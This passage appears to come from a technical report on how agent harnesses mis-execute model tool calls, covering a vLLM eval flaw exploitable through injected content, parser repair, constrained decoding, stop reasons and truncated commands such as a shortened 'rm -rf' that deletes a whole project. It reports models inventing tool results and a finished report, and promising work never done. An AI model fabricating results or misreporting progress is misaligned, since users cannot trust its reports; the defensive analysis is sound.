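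An executed mention, in which the parser runs a call the model only quoted, is the parser failure most likely to cause an unintended action. The evidence for it is weaker than for lost calls. It comes from laboratory tests and from parsers that permit the error, and there is no well-documented incident in which a quoted call did damage.

### CVE-2025-9141

vLLM (2025) disclosed in a security advisory on 20 August 2025 that its parser for Qwen3-Coder tool calls could run code while reading a call. Qwen3-Coder writes every value as bare text, and the parser uses the schema to convert it. When the schema gave no type, or one the parser did not know, the parser passed the text to eval, a Python function that runs text as code and returns the result. Any logged-in user who could get the model to put code into an argument could run that code on the server.

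The parser's developer presumably chose eval for convenience, because it turns the text "[1, 2]" into a list. But eval also executes any other expression, so the parser treats the model's output as trusted code, even though that output depends on whatever is in the model's prompt.

The harness's argument checks, approval prompts and sandbox could not stop this code because it ran in the serving stack before the harness received the call. Although the harness itself did not run the code, the case still fits the definition of an unsafe mismatch if H(x) includes everything that the software around the model does with x. The output specified a value to pass to a tool, and the server executed that value as code.

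Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates the parser's addition to vLLM to July 2025, about a month before the flaw became public. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.0 until 0.10.1.1, which fixed it and came out on the day of the advisory. OSV's vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) scores its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it as important rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That rating may understate the risk for agents, which read web pages and files that other people wrote. These can influence the arguments of an agent's calls, so an attacker might not need an account.

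The fix is to read a value as data. vLLM's later version of this parser used literal_eval, a Python function that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. The parser keeps any other text as a string.

### The same model on different hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the public test for hosts of its Kimi models, sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own API. One measure is schema accuracy, the share of calls whose arguments fit the schema. The other asks whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as the official API does:

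```
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

True positives (TP) are requests on which both the host and the official API call a tool, false positives (FP) are those on which only the host does, and false negatives (FN) are those on which only the official API does. A host can't be expected to achieve a perfect F1 score because the model samples its output at random. Repeated runs of the official API averaged about 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84% for Kimi K2 0905, so Moonshot accepts scores above 73% and 80% respectively.

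These are some of the results from 15 November 2025. The rows for vLLM and SGLang are for the open-source servers themselves.

| Host | K2 0905: replies with calls | Schema accuracy | K2 Thinking: replies with calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 1,703 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 2,071 | 86.91% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.70% | 3,657 | 83.05% |
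| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% | 2,128 | 87.22% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.13% | 1,874 | 95.52% |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | 1,893 | 84.63% |

A host that scores well on one model may not score well on the next, as DeepInfra's results show. A host with perfect schema accuracy can also behave differently from the original. Groq's schema accuracy on K2 0905 was 100%, but its F1 was only 69.52%. Moonshot advises hosts to add constrained decoding, but a host that does so can still make calls, with valid arguments, that the official API would not have made.

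The most worrying result for safety is that Chutes, serving K2 Thinking, called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's official API did so on 1,958. Of those Chutes replies, 3,037 passed the schema check, so more than a thousand contained a valid call where Moonshot's API made none. The benchmark does not execute the calls, so it cannot show whether any would have done harm, but a harness would have had no formal reason to reject them.

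Moonshot AI returned to the problem in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the differences between hosts widespread and traces many of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, which are unrelated to parsers.

A detailed account of one gap comes from an engineer who ran K2 0905 on vLLM. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the server at first returned 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. There were three causes:

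- vLLM left out the opening of the assistant's message, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template did not declare this one.
- vLLM converted an empty message into a list. The template expected a string and printed the list's code into the prompt.
- Kimi expects identifiers such as "functions.search:0" on earlier calls. When the history contained "search:0" instead, the model imitated it, and the parser threw away the whole call because it could not find the full stop.

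Two of the three faults were in the prompt, so a missing call is weak evidence of a parser fault, even though the loss shows up in the parser.

After the repairs, vLLM returned 1,007 valid calls, but another 318 failed the check. In some of these, the model had called a tool that was not in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks the tokens for any tool not in the request, but vLLM had no equivalent.

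A model's call to a function the user never granted can be dangerous, depending on how the harness looks up names. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), from the research company Answer.AI, describes this problem in solveit, a programming environment where any Python function can become a tool once the user grants access. Its demonstration gives Claude a single tool for reading web pages, but the harness looks up names among all the functions the program has loaded. If the harness runs whatever function it finds, a well-formed call will succeed even without the user's grant. Answer.AI wants model APIs to enforce the list of tools, as it says OpenAI's does. With any model host, a harness can also protect itself by checking each call's name against the tools it sent in that request before looking up the function.

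## Tool arguments: schemas, validation and silent repair

After the parser has found a call and the harness has confirmed that the tool exists, the call can still fail because of its arguments. Three properties matter, and an argument can have any of them without the others:

- **Schema fit:** its name, type and nesting match the tool's definition. The number 42 does not fit a field for text.
- **Executability:** the tool can run with it. The path "carts.py" is valid text, but the tool cannot edit a file that does not exist.
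- **Preserved meaning:** the tool acts on the argument as the model's convention specifies.

A harness can check that arguments fit the schema before it runs anything, and the tool usually reports an argument that it can't execute. But a schema check can't detect a change of meaning. Chen and colleagues describe an example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding harness (issue 3037). The model wrote a commit message, the note that goes with a saved set of changes, and put some of the words between backticks, as programmers do to mark code. The harness passed the message to the program git through a shell, which runs any text between backticks as a command and substitutes the output, so those words vanished from the message.

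The argument was valid text and the commit went through. Here only a few words were lost, but the same handling could do real damage with a message like this one:

```
git commit -m "Drop the `rm -rf build` step"
```

The shell would delete the build folder while saving a message about it. The harness could prevent this by passing the message directly to git, without a shell. If the model had written the whole command line itself, it would have been expected to follow the shell's rules, and the mistake would have been the model's.

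### Schemas compared with prose

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested how much a schema helps. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight maintenance tasks, such as finding a fault in server logs or correcting a configuration file. They described the tools in three ways: in prose, in JSON schemas, and in JSON schemas with error messages that named the faulty field. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same source, so neither contained more information. The model had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps for each task. They ran every combination with three random seeds and had 276 runs left after excluding 12 that timed out.

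| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the schema | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by about a third, but unhelpful calls more than tripled. Part of that rise may be because more calls passed the check and could then be counted as unhelpful. The unhelpful calls are not contract mismatches, because the sandbox did what they specified. The detailed error messages made no difference, perhaps because the model was too weak to use them. The model solved no tasks under any condition, so the experiment cannot show whether schemas help an agent finish its work. The result also may not apply to the far larger models in commercial agents.

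### The Pi edit tool

Large models break schemas too, as the invented fields that Ronacher investigated in July 2026 show. Each entry in Pi's list of replacements may contain only an oldText and a newText, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote entries like this:

```json
{
  "oldText": "return subtotal",
  "newText": "return subtotal - discount",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

Over repeated trials the extra field had more than a dozen names, among them matchCase, in_file, notes, cost and oldText2.

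Ronacher could reproduce the fault only with another user's session logs. The failure rate was about 20%. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved that rate, and strict mode ended the failures. The OpenAI Codex models he tried did not show the problem.

Because Pi rejected the malformed calls, no unsafe action followed, and the only cost was the wasted attempts.

Ronacher hypothesizes that the stray fields appear because Anthropic trained the newer models in a forgiving harness like Claude Code. There, a call with a stray field would still have completed the task and earned its reward, so training would have done little to discourage stray fields. Claude Code's own edit tool takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag called replace_all, and Ronacher guesses that the model has learned that an edit may include one optional field. Pi's format doesn't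 define such a field, so the model makes up a name for it each time.

This would explain the variety of names and the difference between older and newer models, but not, in any obvious way, why removing earlier thinking should halve the failure rate. A more direct test would be to replay the same sessions with a flat edit tool and see whether the invented fields disappear. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* indirectly supports the general idea that a schema should match the model using it. It tells developers to use the version of the documented edit tool that matches their model, because older versions may not work with newer models.

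### Repairs that keep the meaning and repairs that lose it

Silent repair means changing a malformed tool call into a valid one and running it without telling the model or the user. Ronacher found a good deal of it in Claude Code's compressed source. Claude Code drops unknown fields, converts values to the expected type, fixes broken Unicode escapes (the codes that stand for special characters), and accepts alternative names for arguments, such as old_str for old_string.

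Suppose a tolerant harness receives the entry above, drops `requireUnique` and makes the edit. The field's name suggests that the tool should replace the passage only if it occurs once. If the tool already refuses ambiguous matches, dropping the field changes nothing. If the tool replaces every match, dropping the field removes the only condition that would have stopped the edit from breaking a second function that contains the same line, and the model still receives a report of success.

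If Ronacher is right, the field may be noise, and the model might just as well have written "cost", but the harness cannot determine this from the call. Since the convention gives requireUnique no meaning, M(x) is undefined here, and any response other than a reported refusal is a mismatch. Refusing requires only one more attempt, even if the stray field looks as harmless as "notes", while dropping a restriction can do much more harm. If a model adds "dry_run: true" to a call to a deletion tool that has no such field, it is apparently asking for a list of what the tool would delete, but a harness that drops the field will delete the files.

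A repair preserves meaning when every plausible reading of the malformed call leads to the same action. The losses in this table are hypothetical.

| Repair | When it preserves meaning | How it can lose meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming an argument | The alternative name can stand for only one argument | A copying tool receives "path", which could be the source or the destination |
| Converting a type | The text has only one value in the new type | Python's bool function turns the text "false" into true, so "overwrite: false" permits overwriting |
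| Fixing a broken character code | Only one character could have been there | The repaired path names a different existing file |
| Dropping an unknown field | The field only comments on the call | The field limits the action, as dry_run does |
| Filling in a missing value | The tool's definition states the default | A deletion tool treats a missing filter as "all records" |

In issue 668 of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, a model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but left out which coworker to ask. The harness accidentally supplied None, Python's empty value, and ran the tool. The tool tried to handle None as text and failed, and the user saw the error "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'". The crash at least stopped the call in this case, which is another from Chen and colleagues, whereas a tool that accepted None would have continued with an argument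 the model never gave.

LangChain's issue 11408 involved a similar repair, but to an answer instead of a tool argument. The harness had asked a model for YES or NO, and the model didn't reply with just one of those words. The developers loosened the parser to accept "Not relevant (NO)". This repair preserves meaning, since the reply contains the required word and the rest agrees with it. A looser parser that searched a reply for either word would be riskier, because if the question were whether to approve a payment, it could treat "I cannot say YES to this" as approval.

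Chen and colleagues attribute 62 of the 255 bugs in their study to unexpected tool arguments. Only nine of the 62 produced a wrong result without warning; the others led to crashes, error messages, repeated attempts or, in one case, a hang. Silent failures are probably more common than this suggests, because people can only report bugs they notice. Developers merged harness fixes for 22 of the 62, and these fixes commonly validate the call before running it.

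### The robustness principle

Developers who build tolerant harnesses can appeal to the robustness principle, a long-standing idea in network engineering. The 1980 Internet Protocol specification advised programmers to follow the rules closely in what their software sends and to be generous in what it accepts. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, explains the reasoning. Every specification has gaps that careful programmers may fill differently, and a protocol that people use is far more valuable than one that is perfect only on paper. Many engineers credit the principle with much of the internet's success.

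The argument is somewhat persuasive for agents, because much of what a model writes follows no published specification and harness developers usually cannot retrain the model. Rejecting tool calls also has drawbacks. Of the 29 Gemini CLI bugs with unexpected arguments, 13 were loops in which the agent kept repeating a failing action. If Pi had ignored the stray fields, it would have made the correct edit on the first attempt.

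However, one classic statement of the principle, from 1996, offers little support for silent repair because it tells programmers to discard faulty input when in doubt. Repairing a message means acting on a guess about what the sender meant, which the receiver avoids by discarding the whole message and taking no action. Thomson and Schinazi note that some people read the principle as permitting such guesses.

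They argue that tolerance of unexpected input damages a protocol over time. When one program accepts another's errors, nobody has a reason to fix them, and newer programs must accept the same errors to be usable. Eventually the error becomes part of the standard in practice. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some widely deployed servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, so client developers had to make sure their messages never ended that way. Ronacher similarly expects that the more training happens inside one dominant agent harness, the more every other harness will have to copy its quirks.

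Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", or failing visibly so that whoever caused an error learns of it and fixes it. They limit this advice to cases where someone can update the faulty side. The comparison with agents is imperfect because, when Pi returns an error, the model can correct the call within that session, but its weights do not change, and the next session may go wrong in the same way. A strict independent harness protects its own users without improving the model. A strict harness used for training could do both. The Board approved the document with broad but not unanimous support, because some engineers doubted that its advice applies in every situation.

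A strict protocol can still be flexible if its rules cover the variations. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset its connection after any invalid update. Many operators instead treated the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard set exact rules for this practice. Similarly, a harness could state in a tool's definition that it accepts old_str as well as old_string, making both names part of the contract. It could also report ignored fields in the tool's result. That would be enough for a file search, but the notice would come too late for a deletion.

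### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls instead of repairing them. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the usual method. The serving stack compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for which tokens may come next in each. Before the model picks a token, the server sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. If p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, the new probability is:

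```
p'(t) = p(t) / Z   if t is permitted
p'(t) = 0          otherwise
```

In the Pi example, the model can only close the entry once the newText string ends. It can't add a requireUnique field because the comma that would introduce it has a probability of zero.

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict mode ensures that the tool's name is valid and that the arguments match the schema. If a booking tool expects a whole number of passengers, the call will contain 2, not "2" or "two". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a reply that reaches the token limit may break off before the structure is complete. When a field allows only certain words, Claude may also return one with different capitalisation, and the reply will contain no error. A harness that requires an exact match could then fail to recognise a value from its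 own schema.

Strict mode also covers only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's version cannot enforce numeric limits or text lengths, and it rejects schemas that include them. A refund tool with a $100 ceiling therefore still needs a check in the harness. Complex schemas take longer to compile, so Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional arguments per request. It suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems. Ronacher presumes these limits are why Claude Code does not use strict mode.

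### What it costs

The formula suggests that a constraint will be harmful when the model had put most of its probability on forbidden tokens, because Z is then small and the server forces a continuation to which the model assigned low probability. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) also predicts that the harm depends on how much probability lay outside the permitted set.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it during generation, using 200 school mathematics problems and five runs per condition. Enforcement lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 95.1% to 93.9%, that of gpt-oss-20b from 79.5% to 75.1%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.5% to 55.2%, though the gpt-oss-20b result was noisier than the Qwen3-8B one. It also slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on the two models he timed. The losses may differ in an agent,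 because the experiment tested mathematical answers rather than tool calls. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) argues that the loss of quality comes largely from how current systems enforce constraints. If so, better methods could avoid much of it.

Verma found that enforcing the schema on tool calls caused no loss but brought little gain. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement did not change how often they chose the right function and arguments. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. About two thirds of the additional valid calls were therefore wrong, and a harness would have rejected them without enforcement.

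A constraint can also stop an agent from using its tools at all. Li and colleagues found this in a commercial system that combined tools with a required JSON format for the final answer. Each feature worked alone, but with both on, several open-weight models stopped calling tools and still returned an answer in the required format. The server applied the answer's schema from the first token, which blocked the marker that opens a tool call because it was not valid JSON. Li and colleagues restored the calls by letting the model use its tools first and enforcing the format in a second pass. Anthropic avoids the conflict by not applying the answer's grammar to tool calls. This fault causes no unauthorised action, but the user may receive an answer that looks researched and contains no outside information.

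### What it cannot catch

Constrained decoding ensures that a call fits its schema, but it does little to secure the other two properties. It can't check whether cart.py exists, and it allows backticks in a commit message because they are valid text. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of errors that remain when every call fits its schema, such as choosing a permitted but wrong option or omitting an optional argument that the model could have inferred from the request. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found 13 errors of meaning in its tests, after excluding 10 that came from an overly literal scoring method.

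Strict mode does not recover a lost restriction either. Blocking requireUnique is purely beneficial if the field was noise, but if it expressed a condition, strict mode removes that condition just as the tolerant harness did. It does so before the call is written, so no log will contain the condition. Formally there is no mismatch, because the harness runs the call the model wrote. The model can at least see in the conversation that its call contained no such condition, whereas after a silent repair the history may show a condition that was never applied.

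Required arguments pose a similar problem. In the CrewAI case, strict mode would have prevented the crash by forcing the model to name a colleague. But if the model left the name out because it had no basis for choosing one, it would now have to invent a name, and the question could go to the wrong agent without causing a visible error. Anthropic advises developers to make arguments required where possible because this keeps the grammar small, but doing so increases this risk. A developer can reduce the risk by allowing the argument to be null and having the harness request the missing information when it is null. Anthropic permits at most 16 arguments with alternative types, such as string or null, in one request.

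## Stop conditions and incomplete output

Checking a tool call's arguments is useful only if the model has finished writing them. A model can run out of tokens halfway through a call, and the harness then depends on the stop reason to detect that the call is incomplete. API vendors define stop reasons differently, and some servers report the wrong one.

### Stop reasons in the main APIs

The table compares three APIs. It draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Chat*, and Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* and *GenerateContentResponse*. The OpenAI column covers the Chat Completions API, whose format many other vendors copy.

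| Why generation ended | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `end_turn` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| The model wrote a stop string that the developer had chosen | `stop_sequence` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| The model called a tool | `tool_use` | `tool_calls` | No separate value |
| The reply reached the token limit in the request | `max_tokens` | `length` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| The reply filled the context window | `model_context_window_exceeded` | No separate value | No separate value |
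| The server paused unfinished work | `pause_turn` | No separate value | `CONTINUATION` |
| The model declined, or a filter stepped in | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY` and several others |
| The tool call was malformed or not allowed | No separate value | No separate value | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` |

OpenAI and Google use the same finish reason for a natural ending and a stop string, so a harness can't tell whether the model had more to write. Gemini also has no finish reason for a tool call, and a reply that contains one can end with `STOP`. A harness that runs tools only when it sees `tool_calls` would ignore that call. In 2024 a developer reported in *Open AI API Compatibility*, a thread on Google's forum, that Gemini's OpenAI-style interface returned `stop` whenever the model called a tool, which broke the agent's loop.

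A harness that treated Anthropic's `pause_turn` and Gemini's `CONTINUATION` both as "paused" and continued in the same way would get one of them wrong. `pause_turn` means that a loop of server-side tools, such as web searches, has reached its limit, which is ten rounds by default. The harness adds the partial reply to the conversation and sends everything back. `CONTINUATION`, which is new with Gemini 4, means that the reply has reached the cap on a single request, which is 65,536 tokens if the server streams the reply and 32,768 if it doesn't. The harness must then resend the original request with a code taken from the reply, without adding the partial text.

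Some of Google's finish reasons indicate a fault in the request. For example, Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists one for a missing thought signature, a code that lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning. A gateway that passes requests to many vendors has to merge such specific reasons into broader ones. OpenRouter, one such gateway, has only five values in its *ChatFinishReasonEnum*, including a generic "error".

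Vendors also add new values, so a harness written before Gemini 4 has no rule for `CONTINUATION`. Anthropic's sample code handles any value it doesn't recognise as if the model had finished. The harness in *How to Build a Harness* raises an error instead. This is an example of failing closed, which means refusing to act when an input is incomplete, ambiguous or unknown. The error interrupts the agent, but it prevents a partial answer from being treated as complete.

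Other harnesses, including Codex, continue the loop only if the reply contains tool calls. Featherless' *FinishReason* documents such a loop, which records the stop reason so that developers can notice truncated or filtered replies. It justifies the design by saying that the stop reason and the presence of tool calls agree in practice. But if a complete call arrives with `stop`, a loop that follows the stop reason loses the call. If a truncated call arrives with `length`, a loop that looks only for calls may run it.

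Tool calls that arrive with a `finish_reason` of `stop` can be hard to reproduce. In *Function call with finish_reason of stop*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user sent GPT-4o 500 requests that required a tool call and got a `finish_reason` of `tool_calls` every time.

### Half a file saved as a whole one

A harness that checks the stop reason still depends on the server to report it correctly. In *fix*, pull request 2021 for Qwen Code, a coding harness from Alibaba's Qwen team, sundapeng (2026) reports that Alibaba's own model service, DashScope, sometimes gave the stop reason `stop` when a reply had reached the token limit.

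Suppose that a user asks for a 500-line component in a new file, that each line takes 20 tokens, and that the limit is 8,000 tokens per reply. The file alone needs 10,000 tokens. The model spends 250 tokens on an introductory sentence and the start of the call, which leaves 7,750 for the contents, or 387 and a half lines. The arguments then end like this, with most of the file left out here:

```
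{"file_path": "/tmp/test.tsx", "content": "import React ... const total = items.red
```

The rest happens without any warning:

1. The server reports `stop`, so the harness's check for the token limit does not fire.
2. The arguments are not valid JSON, because the text breaks off inside a string. A library called jsonrepair adds the missing quotation mark and brace.
3. The repaired arguments fit the schema, which requires only a path and some text.
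4. The tool write_file saves 387 and a half lines and reports success.

This silent repair is especially risky because the harness makes up the end of the model's message. An incomplete call denotes no action, so M(x) is "no action" while H(x) is "save a partial file". If the path had pointed to an existing file, the tool would also have replaced its contents, and the user would have lost whatever the missing lines were meant to preserve. Truncated source code usually fails when someone runs it, but a customer list that stops at the letter M may look complete.

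sundapeng describes a second outcome, in which the truncated call fails the schema check. The error message does not mention truncation, so the model sends the same oversized file again, indefinitely. The order of the arguments probably decides which outcome occurs. If the model writes the path first, the repaired call has everything it needs. If it writes the contents first, the path is missing and the check fails.

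The project accepted sundapeng's fix on 2 March 2026. It works in four layers:

1. The parser that assembles the streamed arguments checks whether they end inside a string or with a brace still open. This does not depend on the server's report.
2. If they do and the server said `stop`, the converter changes the stop reason to `length`.
3. The code that manages the turn marks every pending call in that reply as truncated.
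4. The scheduler, which runs the tools, rejects marked calls to write_file and edit and advises the model to split the content. For other tools it adds this advice only if the arguments fail their check.

The third layer marks every call in the reply, so a complete edit followed by a truncated one is also rejected, and the model only has to try again. A cut between two calls is harder to catch because the JSON is complete and a false `stop` makes the reply look finished.

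sundapeng applies the detection only to OpenAI-style APIs, stating that Anthropic never emits truncated calls and that Gemini's software returns complete ones with a reliable stop reason. Anthropic's own advice on retrying incomplete tool calls contradicts the first claim. For Gemini, a developer who sent the same request to Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly got three different results. Some runs returned a complete call with `STOP`, and others returned partial arguments of about 56 to 60 kilobytes with `MAX_TOKENS`. In the remaining runs the reply was `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` with no content at all. The stop reasons were correct, but a harness that ignored them could still have run a partial call.

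### Which truncated calls are safe to run

sundapeng limited the rejections to file edits because other tools "fail safely at worst". nonoqing (2026), in *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_t…*, pull request 643 for the agent harness BitFun, draws the line almost the other way round. BitFun's research agent kept rewriting long files from scratch and reaching the same limit each time. Since 11 May 2026 the harness has closed the open string, saved what there is and told the model to continue with another call. It refuses to do this if the text breaks off after a comma or colon, because it would then have to invent a value.

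| Truncated call | Qwen Code | BitFun |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a whole file | Rejects it | Saves the part and warns the model |
| Editing a passage | Rejects it | Refuses it |
| Shell command | Runs it if the repaired arguments pass the check | Refuses it |

A shell command shows the danger in Qwen Code's rule. Suppose that a model has used up nearly all its tokens on a long explanation and then asks to delete a build folder:

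```
Whole command:    rm -rf /home/ana/project/build
Truncated:        rm -rf /home/ana/project
```

The truncated command is valid and deletes the entire project. Qwen Code's rule would allow it because the shell tool is not an editing tool, although a sandbox or an approval prompt might still stop it. BitFun would refuse it. Neither pull request reports such a deletion, and most truncations would leave a path that doesn't exist. But a harness doesn't need to take the risk, since retrying uses few resources.

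Qwen Code's protection against incomplete files doesn't cover shell commands, which can also create them. Programmers often create a file by placing its text inside a shell command, between two copies of an end marker. If the closing marker is missing, bash prints a warning, treats the end of the command as the end of the text, and writes the incomplete file.

BitFun's rule of saving partial output is reasonable for a new report, since the model receives a warning and can add the rest. The rule is weaker when the call replaces an existing file, because the old version is gone before the warning arrives. Another program may also read the partial file before the model completes it, as a web server might if it reloads its settings on every change.

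A truncated call is safe to run only if everything it does is part of what the complete call would have done, so tool names alone are too crude a way to sort safe calls from unsafe ones. Appending text to a file usually passes this test. Overwriting a file does not, and neither does any command whose later words limit the effect of earlier ones, such as a database deletion that ends with the condition specifying which rows to delete.

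### Truncation mistaken for another fault

A harness can refuse a truncated call but misreport the cause. The open-source coding harness opencode did this, according to a bug report. It capped replies at 32,000 tokens, even for a Claude Opus model that could write 128,000, and the model's thinking could use up to 16,000 tokens of that limit. A request for a file of about 35 kilobytes could exceed the remaining tokens.

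When the arguments were not valid JSON, opencode treated the call as a request for an invalid tool, although the tool's name was correct. The model received a generic error, started again and ran out of tokens at a different point. opencode has a check for repeated calls, but it only matches identical arguments, and these differed each time. opencode also wrongly treated the stop reason `length` as a normal ending, so the session could exit without writing the file.

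According to the report, when the check for repeated calls does fire inside a sub-agent, opencode asks the user for permission to continue. But a sub-agent has no screen on which anyone could answer. The main agent waited 20 to 30 minutes, until an outside timer cancelled the session.

The report suggests that opencode should tell the model its output was truncated whenever the tool name is valid but the JSON is broken. This would usually be right, but a model can also break the JSON by forgetting to escape a quotation mark. If it were then told that its output was truncated, it would split a file that wasn't too long and might repeat the escaping mistake. Checking the stop reason and looking for an unclosed string, as Qwen Code does, gives better evidence of truncation.

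Correctly diagnosing truncation doesn't make the file fit within the model's output limit. In *fix(core): recover from truncated tool calls via multi-turn continuation*, wenshao (2026) proposed in April that Qwen Code retry with the model's full output limit, or 64,000 tokens if that is higher. If the reply is still too long, the harness keeps the partial text and asks the model to resume up to three times before rejecting the call. The harness adds each request to the history as a user message, although the user did not write it.

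The same proposal fixes a more dangerous bug in the retries. Qwen Code did not clear its list of pending calls before trying again, so the harness could run the calls from the truncated attempt as well as the new ones. This is harmless if it only writes the same file twice, but it could also send the same payment twice.

### Tool results that the model writes itself

A reply can also continue past the tool call. Early agent frameworks read tool calls from labelled lines of text, as the LangChain agent in issue 1358 did, and added the tool's result on a line labelled "Observation". A language model continues the text it is given, and the most likely line after a tool call is an observation. Harnesses therefore gave the API the stop string "Observation:" so that generation ended before the model could write its own result.

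Stop strings can fail to stop a reply or cut off a valid one. According to Google Cloud, Gemini's API cuts the reply where the string first occurs, and matching is case-sensitive. If the stop string is "Observation:", a model that writes "observation:" would carry on, while a genuine answer with the heading "Observation:" would be cut off there. OpenAI's and Google's APIs would return the same stop reason for the truncated answer as for a finished one.

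Native tool calling, in which the API returns calls as structured data, largely removed the need for stop strings. Models are trained to end their message after a call, often with a control token such as the CALL marker in OpenAI's Harmony format. The tool's result then arrives in a separate message.

Text-based agents remained in use, however. In CrewAI issue 3154, *Agent does not actually invoke tools, only simulates tool usage*, redvelvets reported asking an agent running Qwen2.5-72B to research AI in healthcare. In one reply, the model wrote three web searches, three sets of invented search results and a finished report, but the search tool never ran. redvelvets saw the same behaviour with GPT-4. Since the text continued past the first "Observation:", either the harness had not sent that stop string or the server had not applied it.

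qizwiz (2025), in *Fix Issue #3154*, traced the missing searches to the parser. It looked for the words "Final Answer:" and, on finding them, returned the answer without checking whether the reply also contained an action. qizwiz had first written more than 500 lines of code to detect tools that had not run by watching for changes to files, but a tool that never starts changes no files. The new proposal was nine lines long and raised an error if a reply contained both an action and a final answer.

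An automatic code reviewer found two problems with the check. CrewAI calls the parser through another function that catches every error and returns the raw text as the answer, so in normal use the invented report would still reach the user. The check would also reject a genuine search whose query contained the words "Final Answer:".

Under these agents' convention, the reply contained a search request, but the harness ran nothing. This is a mismatch but not an unsafe action, although a reader might act on the invented findings. A harness that ran the last action in such a reply would be more dangerous. If a model generated a call to list unused backups, an invented result and then a call to delete one of them, the harness would carry out the deletion based on the invented result. A safer parser would discard everything from the first "Observation:" onwards and run only the action before it,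 which has the same effect as a working stop string.

Native tool calling prevents this confusion only if the harness recognises the structured calls. In *Bug in tool invocation for native function calling with Anthropic/Claude*, a CrewAI user reports that version 1.9.3 returned Claude Opus 4.5's tool calls as the agent's answer instead of running them.

### Turns that end too early or not at all

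Chen and colleagues describe Codex issue 10828, in which the agent wrote that it was "continuing now" and would return with results once the work was complete. Codex ends a turn when a message contains no tool call, and this message had none, so the work never happened. A user asked for a notification whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model through training.

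The developer has a point, since the harness handled the message correctly by Codex's convention, and no field distinguishes a promise from a final report. But the user could not see that the work had stopped, and the harness could have displayed that without interpreting the text. A user of another tool, the code editor Cursor, described the same behaviour in August 2025 in *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, and guessed that GPT-5 was relying on a feature that exists only in OpenAI's own interface.

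*BYOK Codex Agent*, another report from a Cursor user, describes a more misleading variant. Turns ended before the model had made a tool call to write a file, and Cursor could still mark them as successful. The requests reached OpenAI's models through a proxy, so the fault could lie with the model, the proxy or Cursor.

Claude sometimes returns an empty message, two or three tokens with no content and the stop reason `end_turn`, often because the harness has added text right after a tool's result. According to Anthropic, the history then shows the user speaking after every result, and Claude ends its turn to follow that pattern. Sending the empty reply back does not help, so Anthropic recommends removing the added text and, as a last resort, sending a new user message that asks Claude to continue.

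When Kimi K2.5 returned empty answers after completing its tool calls, one developer changed the harness to show the most recent text the model had written earlier in the conversation. That text may be only a plan, and the user could mistake it for a report of what the model did.

The harness also has to detect when a tool has finished. In Codex issue 4337, also from Chen and colleagues, a shell command started a second process and then exceeded its time limit. Codex killed the command but not the second process, which kept the command's output pipes open. Codex was waiting for those pipes to close, so it stayed in the "working" state.

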